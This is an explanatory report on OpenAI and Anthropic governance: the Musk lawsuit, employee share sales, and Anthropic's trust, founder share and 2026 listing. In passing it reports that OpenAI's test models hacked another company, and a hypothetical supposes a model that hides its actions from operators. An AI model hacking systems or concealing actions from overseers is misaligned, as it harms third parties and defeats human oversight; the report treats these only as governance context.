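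The time limit depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and, by his account, OpenAI dropped its profit caps. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that the judge had twice refused to decide the matter without a jury because the facts were in dispute. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts the cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The jury found that Musk's claims arose before those dates.

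The outcome removed a serious threat to OpenAI's investors but did not settle the question that made the case important. No court has decided whether a charity may turn a business built on donations into one owned mostly by investors and staff, or on what terms. The conditions negotiated by the attorneys general are still the closest thing to an official answer, but they would not bind a court in another case.

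Musk called the result a technicality and promised to appeal, but appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge thought there was substantial evidence for this one. She said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was only advisory, so the decision was formally the judge's. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, though it can make the outcome look more legitimate.

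He could not appeal immediately because other claims in the lawsuit were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which follows the case into August 2026, reports that she had not yet granted the request and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI did bring an appeal that summer, but in a separate dispute over trade secrets.

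The open claims are mainly about competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft limited competition by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding its rivals and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before ruling. OpenAI has brought claims against Musk for unfair competition and interference with its business. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that in July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. A separate antitrust case, which Musk's companies brought in Texas over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, is due for trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

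## Employee share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

While OpenAI's investors were bargaining for a new corporate structure, some of them also bought shares from its staff. Current and former employees sold about $16 billion of OpenAI stock in four transactions between late 2024 and August 2026. Anthropic's staff had two chances to sell shares before the company listed in November 2026, and the listing gave them a third.

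These sums are much larger than the roughly $1 billion that sellers hoped to share when OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023. Employees may therefore now be more anxious before a sale closes and more independent afterwards.

| Company and date | Valuation | Sum sold | Buyer | Who could sell | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157bn | About $1.5bn | SoftBank | Current and former staff with stock units over two years old | $10m, with at least $2m assured to former staff |
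| OpenAI, mid-2025 | $300bn | $1bn | SoftBank | Staff, terms not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500bn | $6.6bn, out of $10.3bn approved | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price | Current and former staff with two years' service | $30m |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852bn | About $7bn | OpenAI | Current and former staff | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $61.5bn | Several hundred million dollars | Anthropic | Current and former staff with two years' service | 20% of holdings, up to $2m |
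| Anthropic, April 2026 | $350bn | Less than the $5bn to $6bn available | Outside investors | Current and former staff with one year's service | Not disclosed |

Reports from the time of OpenAI's October 2025 share sale put the company's valuation at $500 billion. Clark (2025) reported that figure for Bloomberg during the negotiations, in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. Reuters and CNBC each reported it from a source when the sale closed, and RTÉ carried the Reuters story as *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. Some later articles give $400 billion, which Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, traces to coverage of a Wall Street Journal story from May 2026.

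Anthropic's 2026 employee share sale has also been linked to two company valuations, $350 billion and $380 billion, and both are correct. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that the lower figure was the value before investors in that winter's funding round added their cash. The higher figure includes the $30 billion they invested. Staff received the same price those investors had paid, $25.91 a share after adjusting for a later share split, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

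### How OpenAI's sales grew

About 400 current and former OpenAI employees qualified to sell shares to SoftBank in late 2024, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI employed more than 2,000 people at the time, and the rest had joined too recently to qualify. Most of the staff therefore had no direct interest in whether the sale went ahead, though they may have hoped to take part in a later one.

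SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share, in line with the October 2024 funding round. The eligible stock was worth $2 billion, so up to $400 million of it might have gone unsold, and OpenAI planned to give current employees priority if that happened. Later reports put the total sold at about $1.5 billion, which suggests that SoftBank's offer covered everyone who wanted to sell. Goldman noted that three Anthropic founders also seemed eligible to sell under the looser rules of June 2024, if they still owned OpenAI shares.

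The October 2025 sale was about four times as large. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025) reports that OpenAI first planned for $6 billion, then approved up to $10.3 billion. Staff sold roughly two-thirds of the approved amount, according to the same article. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million. Smalera reports that more than 600 people sold shares and about 75 of them reached the new limit. Those 75 would have received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, while the others averaged roughly $8 million each.

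OpenAI needed to keep its employees. Meta was offering OpenAI researchers very high pay in 2025, and several had left, including a co-creator of ChatGPT. Clark describes share sales as an important way for a private company to retain staff without going public or being sold. OpenAI's investors could not sell in this offer, so all the buyers' money went to current and former employees.

Smalera goes further and argues that such sales have become a form of pay. The high limit favoured the people with the best offers elsewhere, and OpenAI, like the payments company Stripe, has held one sale after another. He also gives the counterargument that someone who joined OpenAI in 2018 had waited a long time for a return that a stock market listing would once have provided. Smalera works for Augment, whose affiliate brokers trades in private shares, so his employer benefits if people come to see these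 sales as permanent. Still, OpenAI raised its limit while competing intensely for staff, which fits his reading better than the idea of a single overdue payout.

By August 2026, OpenAI was buying employees' shares itself. It had begun preparing the offer after its $122 billion funding round in March and kept that round's $852 billion valuation, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Javier Avalos, head of the private-market data firm Caplight, said that many OpenAI employees had held fully vested shares for some time and that a company at that stage faces pressure to let them sell.

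### Who pays, and who gains influence

When an employee sells shares to an outside investor, the company's cash and share count stay the same, so other owners keep their percentage stakes. The buyer takes on the risk of holding the shares and receives any future gain.

Buying employees' shares gave an investor little formal power at OpenAI, where the nonprofit chose the directors. But the buyers were often also funding the company. SoftBank bought employees' shares in 2024 and twice in 2025, and in 2025 it also led the $40 billion round on which OpenAI's data centres depended. Thrive had led the previous round and joined the October 2025 purchase. If the board had alienated either firm, OpenAI could have lost both capital and a buyer for its employees' shares, so the staff would have had their own reason to side with the investor.

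When a company buys the shares with its own cash, no investor has to agree. In 2023 Thrive was reportedly willing to complete its purchase only if Altman came back. No outsider could have set such a condition in August 2026, because management and the board controlled both the offer and the money, so sellers needed to please only them.

The company pays for the shares, so its remaining shareholders bear the cost. OpenAI spent $7 billion on about 0.8% of its shares. If OpenAI was really worth $852 billion and retired those shares, it would have been worth $845 billion afterwards with 0.8% fewer shares, so each remaining share would have kept its value. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would have risen from perhaps 22% to about 22.2% of a company worth slightly less.

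The remaining owners lose if a company pays too much for its own shares. If OpenAI had been worth only half its official valuation, it would have paid $7 billion for shares worth $3.5 billion, and the Foundation would have borne about $770 million of the loss. Anthropic's remaining owners, by contrast, gained from its 2025 buyback. The Decoder reports that Anthropic paid the price of that March's funding round, which Protos puts at $5.61 a share after the split. At the offering price of $83, every $100 million that Anthropic spent had bought shares worth almost $1.5 billion, a gain that the employees who sold gave up.

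A buyback also leaves a company with less cash to survive a costly decision. The $7 billion was more than OpenAI had raised in its October 2024 round, and a board that wanted to withhold a profitable model could have used it to cover months of lost sales. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion in commitments, so one purchase of this size would hardly determine whether the board could afford to withhold a model, but yearly purchases at a rising price would take a growing share of the company's reserve.

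Employee share sales can also give a board more time before a listing. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* cites a PitchBook account in which Altman leaned towards September and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, preferred to wait until 2027. Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*, reports that observers took the August sale as a sign that no listing was imminent. Employees who have just received several million dollars will complain less if the company postpones a listing, whether for financial reasons or to deal with a safety problem.

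The sale also went through at March's valuation, even though OpenAI disclosed in July that its test models had hacked another company. News that the sale was complete appeared around 10 August. Because the offer had to stay open for at least 20 business days, it was probably still open when OpenAI made the disclosure or had only recently closed. An outside buyer might have demanded a discount or pulled out, but OpenAI could keep to the price it had chosen.

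### Why Anthropic's 2026 sale fell short

Anthropic used outside buyers for its second employee share sale. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* reported in February that the company had lined up $5 billion to $6 billion from them, but staff chose to sell less than that by the time the sale closed in April.

Employees may have kept their shares because they believed in Anthropic and wanted to stay invested, or because they were waiting for a better price. 金融界, citing The Information, gives the second as a possible reason, since some staff judged that they would do better by selling after the listing. Both kinds of employee expect the shares to rise, so the two motives can't be distinguished from the shortfall alone.

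Employees at both companies gained by waiting to sell. Some OpenAI employees sold to SoftBank at a $300 billion valuation in 2025, and within months others sold at $500 billion. Anthropic's share price more than quadrupled between the 2025 buyback and the 2026 offer. In May, investors paid $58.90 a share, more than twice the price in the April sale. An employee who sold 100,000 shares in April received about $2.6 million for stock that was worth $8.3 million at November's offering price.

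There may also have been fewer shares for sale than the investors assumed. Sellers needed to have worked at Anthropic for at least a year, and the company had employed fewer than 1,000 people at the end of 2024. If about 1,000 current and former staff qualified, they would have had to sell an average of $5 million to $6 million of stock each to use up the buyers' money. Some certainly held that much, but recent hires in ordinary jobs probably did not.

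The form of their pay reduced the supply further. Anthropic has paid staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met. For most of these units, the conditions were about four years' service, met in stages, and a stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Unless Anthropic waived the listing condition for the April sale, staff could not sell shares from the units that carried it.

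Why employees keep their shares matters for a board. Employees who hold them because they believe in the mission may accept a decision that lowers the price, while those waiting for the listing will be particularly keen to avoid delaying it. The $5 billion to $6 billion was the amount investors were willing to buy, and the fact that employees sold less is by itself weak evidence that Anthropic's staff cared unusually little about money.

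Employees who kept their shares entered the summer of 2026 with more at stake in the listing. It mattered more than any tender offer to those with restricted stock units. An employee still owns the same shares after a tender offer fails, but these employees would not have received their shares if the listing had been cancelled. If Anthropic's board had wanted to postpone the listing in October to deal with a dangerous model, it would have had to ask its newer staff to wait for nearly all their equity.

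### Selling after the listing

The listing satisfied that condition, but Anthropic then controlled how quickly its staff could sell. A conventional lock-up stops insiders from selling anything for three to six months. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was instead considering letting holders sell some stock at the offering, with longer restrictions afterwards. The final terms roughly followed that plan.

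Financial Express put the 10% that staff could sell on the first day of trading at up to 316 million shares, including those of former employees, consultants and directors other than the founders. At the offering price, these shares were worth about $26 billion, more than the staff of both companies had sold in all six earlier transactions combined. Actual sales may have been much smaller.

Accounts differ on which results will let staff sell the next 35%. Mint says it will be the first quarterly results, which it expects early in 2027. The schedule in Financial Express shows a large release, up to 1.7 billion shares, after the annual results for 2026. Both are probably describing the same day, because Anthropic's financial year ends in December and American companies usually publish fourth-quarter and full-year figures together. Results for the first quarter of 2027 would come in the spring,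 too late to fit Mint's account.

After that, most employees must use a 10b5-1 plan, in which they commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. US federal rules require at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff, told Business Insider that they can set up a plan only in a five-day window around each quarterly report. Companies normally reserve such rules for senior executives. Other staff at large technology companies usually only have to avoid selling during blackout periods.

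Suppose a safety researcher learns in early March that a new model has failed a serious test and will be released late. Without restrictions, she might be tempted to sell shares before the public finds out, which could be insider trading. Under the plan, she would have fixed her March and April sales months earlier and could not change them in response to the news. Greenip says the plan makes it easier for executives to talk openly with staff about sensitive matters. That could matter for safety as well as finance, because a company that fears insider trading may otherwise share bad test results with only a small group.

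The same researcher may have 5,000 shares due for sale on 20 April under an advance plan. The plan stops her from trading on what she knows, but she will probably get a higher price if the failed test stays confidential until then. Her employer could at least no longer stop her from selling by leaving her off a list, as OpenAI had threatened to do to a departing employee in 2024.

Anthropic's arrangement also spreads sales out. Employees will sell under different plans on different dates, so after the 35% release there should be no single week when most of the staff are waiting for the same payment, as OpenAI's staff were in November 2023. If a board decision lowered the share price, many employees would be hurt a little at a time, but few would lose their only chance to sell.

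### The founders' sales

Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, also sold shares in the April tender offer, according to Protos. So did Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky.

All seven Anthropic founders then sold shares in the IPO. Kommersant's *Каждый из основателей Anthropic получит по $250 млн в ходе IPO*, citing TechCrunch, reported that each planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares, worth about $250 million at the middle of the expected price range. At the final price of $83, each would have received around $280 million before fees. Their combined planned sales almost exactly match the 23.65 million shares that existing holders sold, so the founders seem to have been the only existing holders who sold.

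The founders kept more than 99% of their shares. Each still owns about 3.2% of the company's Class A stock, worth tens of billions of dollars. Their lock-up lasts until about November 2027, though they may transfer up to 29% of the restricted shares from around May. A fall in the share price would therefore cost each of them far more than they have taken out. But someone with $280 million in cash does not need the price to recover, so the founders can support an expensive safety decision more easily than an employee whose wealth is all in shares.

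### Charitable pledges and matching

Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company encourages employees to donate shares by matching their gifts. Mint, drawing on CNBC, reports that employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each.

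An early employee with 100,000 vested shares could give 50,000 to charity. Anthropic would add 150,000, bringing the donation to 200,000 shares, worth $16.6 million at the offering price. The employee would keep 50,000 shares, worth $4.15 million.

Anthropic recorded a cost of $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for matching shares that employees had donated in August. It paid the match in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. The matching rules imply that employees donated between 9 million and 28 million shares. Paying in stock used no cash, but it slightly reduced every other owner's percentage. Gulf News gives Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter as $567 million. Without the matching cost, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

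Giving shares away weakens an employee's personal interest in the share price. If the price halved, the early employee would lose about $2.1 million after her donation, compared with $4.15 million if she had given nothing. But the charities, if they still held the shares, would lose $8.3 million. An employee who cares deeply about those charities could want a high share price more than she did before the donation. She might persuade herself that a risky release is justified because the money will save lives or pay for safety research.

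Irrevocable gifts reduce this problem once the charity has sold the shares, because events at Anthropic can no longer affect the money. Promises to give later keep the donor's plans tied to the company's success. The founders' 80% pledge is mostly a promise of this kind, since they still own nearly all their stock. Pledges also matter under the company's voting rules, because employees who give receive special shares that thezvi describes as almost entirely proportional to what they have pledged.

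### What pending and completed sales do to incentives

The hypothetical engineer in the first section could sell only $2 million of her $15 million in vested shares, so she kept most of her financial interest in the company. OpenAI's $30 million limit in October 2025 could let an employee reduce that interest much more. The table compares that limit with the $2 million limit in Anthropic's 2025 buyback for an employee with $40 million in vested shares. Tax and unvested stock are excluded.

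| | With a $2 million limit | With a $30 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash that depends on the sale going ahead | $2m | $30m |
| Shares left after the sale | $38m | $10m |
| Loss if the share price then halves | $19m | $5m |
| Cash and shares left after that fall | $21m | $35m |

While the sale is pending, the employee with the $30 million limit stands to receive 15 times as much cash, which gives her far more reason to avoid a dispute that might scare off the buyers. Once she has the money, she could resign over an unsafe release and still have $35 million even if the share price halved.

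A larger limit therefore strengthens both effects, making the weeks before the sale closes more dangerous for a board planning a disruptive decision and the months afterwards easier. It also concentrates them among senior people with large holdings, whom the board most needs for information and would find hardest to replace.

The evidence for the first effect is stronger, though still mixed. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff opposed the board while a share sale was pending, but they had several other reasons to oppose it. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the open letter about slowing AI research. At the time, Anthropic's staff were expecting a listing, and OpenAI's had probably just been paid for their shares or were about to be. The signatories spoke out despite the prospect of money, but both companies had supported the letter, and its demands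 did not threaten Anthropic's listing or OpenAI's share sale.

Evidence that completed sales make people more independent is harder to find. The OpenAI researchers who joined Meta in 2025 left before the October sale, and better pay is enough to explain their departures. An employee who resigns on principle after selling might have resigned anyway. OpenAI could learn more from its own records by comparing people who had just passed the two-year mark when a sale opened with colleagues who had just missed it. If the first group left or complained more often over the following year, the cash was probably part of the reason.

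Estimates of employees' wealth are a poor measure of this independence, because they count unsold shares. Mint, citing a CNN report based on data from a private-share marketplace, says about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held equity worth more than $1 million at the listing. Nearly 600 reportedly held more than $100 million. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts employees' combined equity at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million per person. These are rough estimates, because outsiders cannot see individual holdings. Most of the staff had joined within two years, so if the figures include unvested stock, many of these millionaires would lose much of their fortune by resigning.

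Employees with large holdings can also borrow against their shares, and brokers expect some Anthropic staff to do this to buy homes in San Francisco. A loan provides cash without a sale, but it makes the borrower more dependent on the share price. If the price falls far enough, the lender can demand more collateral or sell the shares. An employee who borrowed to buy a house therefore has more to fear from a costly safety decision than one who sold shares to buy a house.

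### When staff expect the next sale

OpenAI has kept to its aim of about one sale a year, and the last three large offers came roughly ten months apart. Employees now plan around them, and one may put off buying a house until the next offer, or turn down a better salary elsewhere because she expects to sell another few million dollars of stock next year.

When share sales are regular, employees gradually come to count them as part of their pay. If OpenAI's board cancelled one to save cash during a safety pause, staff would probably see it as a pay cut, although the company may never have made them a binding promise. Companies that use these sales to keep people also depend on this expectation, because money already paid makes it easier to leave. The hope of another sale, along with unvested shares, has to give people a reason to stay.

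Regular sales also leave the board less time when no sale is pending. In 2023 the directors could in principle have waited a few weeks for the tender offer to close. The August 2026 offer took about five months from the start of preparations to completion. If each sale took that long and one took place every ten months, staff would be waiting for a sale about half the time.

Yet employees who expect another sale have less reason to panic if the current one is threatened. In November 2023 many of OpenAI's staff had never sold any shares and could not know whether they would get another chance. An employee who sold in 2024 and 2025 and expects to sell again next year can treat a cancelled offer as a delay, provided she believes the company will recover. Repeated sales therefore probably make employees less desperate in a small crisis, but they would help much less in one like that of 2023,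 when staff feared the company would soon collapse, ending any chance of another sale.

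## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock market listing

When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, its employees gained a market for their shares and the company gained many outside shareholders. Anthropic had already limited those shareholders' influence. An independent trust elects most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders holds a single share that outvotes everyone else in ordinary stockholder votes. These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from shareholders quite well. They restrain the founders less effectively, and they do not reduce the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay, mostly for computing power.

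### The Trust as Anthropic announced it in 2023

Anthropic wanted people with no stake in the company to choose most of its board, because directors chosen by investors may hesitate to give up investors' money. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a body of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust's rules limit the trustees' financial interest in Anthropic so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. The trustees do not manage the company or decide which models it releases.

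At the end of a 2023 funding round, Anthropic gave the Trust its power by creating Class T stock, which only the Trust would hold. The number of directors the Trust could elect grew as time passed and as the company raised money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, sets out the steps as one, then two, then three of five directors. Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years. The company also gave a board seat to the investors in that round and later ones.

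Stockholders could still undo the arrangement, because a large enough supermajority could amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grew over time. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. A failsafe has some justification, since trustees answer to no electorate and could use their power badly. But it also means the Trust can protect the mission only while the stockholders who want to abolish it fall short of the required supermajority.

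*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this objection early on. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, used a copy of the certificate from the State of Delaware. The certificate required any vote to modify the Trust to reach a "Transfer Approval Threshold". The post reported nothing alarming in the document and considered that slightly reassuring, but said all the earlier concerns still stood in some form.

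The Trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kingston (2026), a business ethics professor who reviewed the public record before the listing, found that the majority lasted only until 22 May, when director Jay Kreps stepped down. By Kingston's count, that left three directors from the Trust and three elected by stockholders.

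Kingston also counted only three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. None specializes in keeping AI systems under human control, although Kingston noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book about the danger of losing that control. thezvi concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees without technical expertise can still choose capable directors, but they will find it harder to judge whether the board is taking a particular danger too lightly.

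### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock. Two carry a claim on the company's profits and assets, and the other three carry only voting rights.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
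| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of votes on general stockholder matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

According to thezvi, Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no votes but generally become Class A stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These shares will also be Class N, thezvi reports, so the fund won't have a say in running the company.

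The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. It carries a fixed proportion of the total vote, about 50.1%. When Anthropic issues more voting stock, the Class F share's votes increase to maintain that proportion.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and on most matters a majority decides how the LLC votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four people can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. The founders also own ordinary shares. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly 22% of the class, although the figures include some options and other rights to shares. When all seven founders agree, they control about 61% of the general vote.

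If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Suppose one founder abstains and the others split three to three over a director who favours an expensive safety measure. If Class A shareholders vote 60% to 40% against the director, the Class F share splits the same way and the director loses. The founders' protection against the market therefore depends on a majority of them agreeing, and a costly safety decision might divide them.

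In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compared Anthropic's successive drafts and found no founder share in the first confidential one. Anthropic added it in a later amendment, before selling any stock to the public. The lawyer thought this sensible because new shareholders could read about the founder share on the cover of the prospectus before they bought. Cloudflare, an internet company, is in court because its founders tried to add such control seven years after listing.

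The founder share (Class F) has no expiry date. Founders can lose their membership in Founder LLC if they quit, sell too many of their shares or give cause for removal. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. Once the share is gone, Class A shareholders decide general matters, and the Trust still elects its directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover harder.

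### Who controls the seven board seats

According to the prospectus cover, the Trust has power over a majority of the board. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, counts four directors for the Trust and three for other stockholders. The Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News adds a qualification about the Trust's fourth seat.

| Seats | How Anthropic fills them | Who controls them |
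|---|---|---|
| Three | The Trust elects and removes the directors | The Trust |
| One | The Trust nominates the director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal | Neither side alone |
| Three | Class A and Class F stockholders elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one other director | The founders, through their 50.1% vote |

The founders are expected to control the nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust formally has that power, so the founders can sit on a committee that can in practice deny the Trust a majority.

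A sitting seventh director is unusually secure and doesn't have to do what the founders want, because the Trust cannot remove that person without the committee, and the committee has no reported power to remove anyone without the Trust. But both sides have to accept a new candidate, so the seat will tend to go to someone the founders trust. If the two sides cannot agree, the seat may stay empty, and the board will have three directors from each side.

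No Anthropic founder sits on the board's safety and risk committee, which consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director.

### If the Trust wants a costly halt and the founders do not

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that should bring in $10 billion in its first year. Outside testers find that the model sometimes hides its actions from its operators. The trustees want to withhold it until researchers understand why. The founders want to release it because they think close monitoring is enough.

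The trustees cannot order a halt. They can raise the matter with the directors they elected, but those directors owe duties to Anthropic as a public benefit corporation and must decide for themselves. If the directors side with the founders, the Trust can replace the three whose seats it fully controls. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with directors would have to make the effort to remove them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

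Suppose instead that the Trust's three directors favour a halt and the three stockholder-elected directors oppose it. If a simple majority decides, the board can lawfully impose the halt only if the seventh director votes for it. If that director votes against, abstains or has not yet been appointed, the motion fails, and the founders, who run the company day to day, go ahead with their plan to release the model.

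Even if the board wins the vote, it needs the founders to carry out the decision. If they refused, the board could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, although the Trust itself could not, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The directors would then face much the same problem as OpenAI's board did in November 2023, because many employees might leave with the founders, and several of Anthropic's shareholders are technology companies that could hire them.

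The founders would have more to lose from leaving than Sam Altman did. If they resigned together, they would give up their places in Founder LLC, and its controlling vote would end after the transition. Most of their wealth would also still be in shares of the company their departure had damaged. That gives both the founders and the directors a reason to bargain.

### If the founders want the halt and the Trust does not

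If the positions are reversed and the founders want the halt, it is much more likely to happen. Management can usually postpone a release without asking the board, and shareholders have too few votes to force the release. Directors who wanted to overrule the founders would need four votes, which means winning over the seventh director. They would then have to find someone able and willing to release a model that its makers considered unsafe.

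Trustees with no money at stake might still oppose a halt. They might think customers such as hospitals depend on the model, or that a less careful competitor would take Anthropic's place. A trustee with a national security background might worry about a foreign rival. The Trust's purpose is to see that Anthropic balances its goals responsibly, which does not always mean choosing the slowest option.

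Anthropic is therefore well placed to make an expensive safety decision if its founders believe in it. If they don't, the decision depends on a director whose appointment the founders could have blocked.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

thezvi makes a stronger claim: that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust could lose even with a majority of the board behind it.

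The most likely way to do this would be to change or abolish the Class T share. In 2023, stockholders could already amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. The listed company has a new class of employee stock, Class E, that votes only on limited matters. According to Libnanews, the Class T arrangements also have their own amendment conditions. The claim is right if Class E can vote on changes to the Trust and the founders and employees together can reach the required threshold.

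The claim is plausible, but the general voting figures do not settle it, and the prospectus cover describes Class E too generally to confirm it. With about 61% of the general votes, the founders would easily have an ordinary majority but would need other votes to reach two-thirds. A separate vote on the Trust's powers might also count each class differently.

Delaware law might also give the Trust some protection. A board normally has to propose a change to a company's certificate of incorporation before stockholders vote on it, so directors loyal to the Trust could refuse to propose one. That would not help if the certificate lets stockholders act without the board, as the 2023 "failsafe" may have been designed to do.

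If thezvi is right, Anthropic's employees hold the deciding votes on the most important check on their employer, and the founders would have to persuade them before removing it. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had no formal vote and could influence their board only by threatening to leave. Class E votes largely follow charitable pledges, so they probably favour people who care about the mission. However, these employees would also own large amounts of stock and would often work for the people asking for their support.

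### The listing of 19 November 2026

Anthropic had marketed its shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83. The offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, including the founders' part. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*, a Bloomberg story, put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares. Investors had ordered nearly seven times the shares available, even though the Nasdaq 100 index had fallen 4.4% over the previous week. The banks running the sale could buy another 147 million shares within 30 days, which would raise a further $12.2 billion at the same price.

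Alongside the public offering, Anthropic arranged to sell another $26 billion of stock directly to chosen investors, in what is called a private placement. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of it. The other buyers included Google, Microsoft and the chip designer AMD. Anthropic's own proceeds from the offering and the placement came to about $105 billion before fees.

Several of these buyers also supply Anthropic's computing power. Besides its cloud contracts with Google and Microsoft, Anthropic will pay up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes. A supplier that buys stock gives its customer money, and part of it comes back as sales. If Anthropic cut back on training, these suppliers could lose both sales and the value of their shares, as Amazon and Nvidia could at OpenAI.

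Google had already agreed to buy $30 billion of notes from Anthropic during 2026, and the chip company Broadcom had agreed to buy $42 billion. Amazon had committed up to $33 billion by June, some of it only if Anthropic reached milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Augment also cites a Fortune report that about half of the recent AI profit gains at Google and Amazon came from raising the value of their Anthropic stakes on their books. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told CNBC that the company planned to keep its Anthropic stock for a long time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

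Either Amazon or Google could influence Anthropic's board more by renegotiating a contract than by voting its shares at an annual meeting. Customers who bought Claude through the two companies' clouds provided 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed by 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026). The two companies also supply much of the computing power that Anthropic needs to serve its other customers.

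### Bills that votes cannot remove

Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that more than $70 billion of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments is due within 12 months, about half of the total by 2030, and the rest by 2045. Again citing Reuters, 24 Chasa reported an earlier count of at least $518 billion over ten years. About 80% of that either could not be cancelled or would be owed even if Anthropic did not use the computing power.

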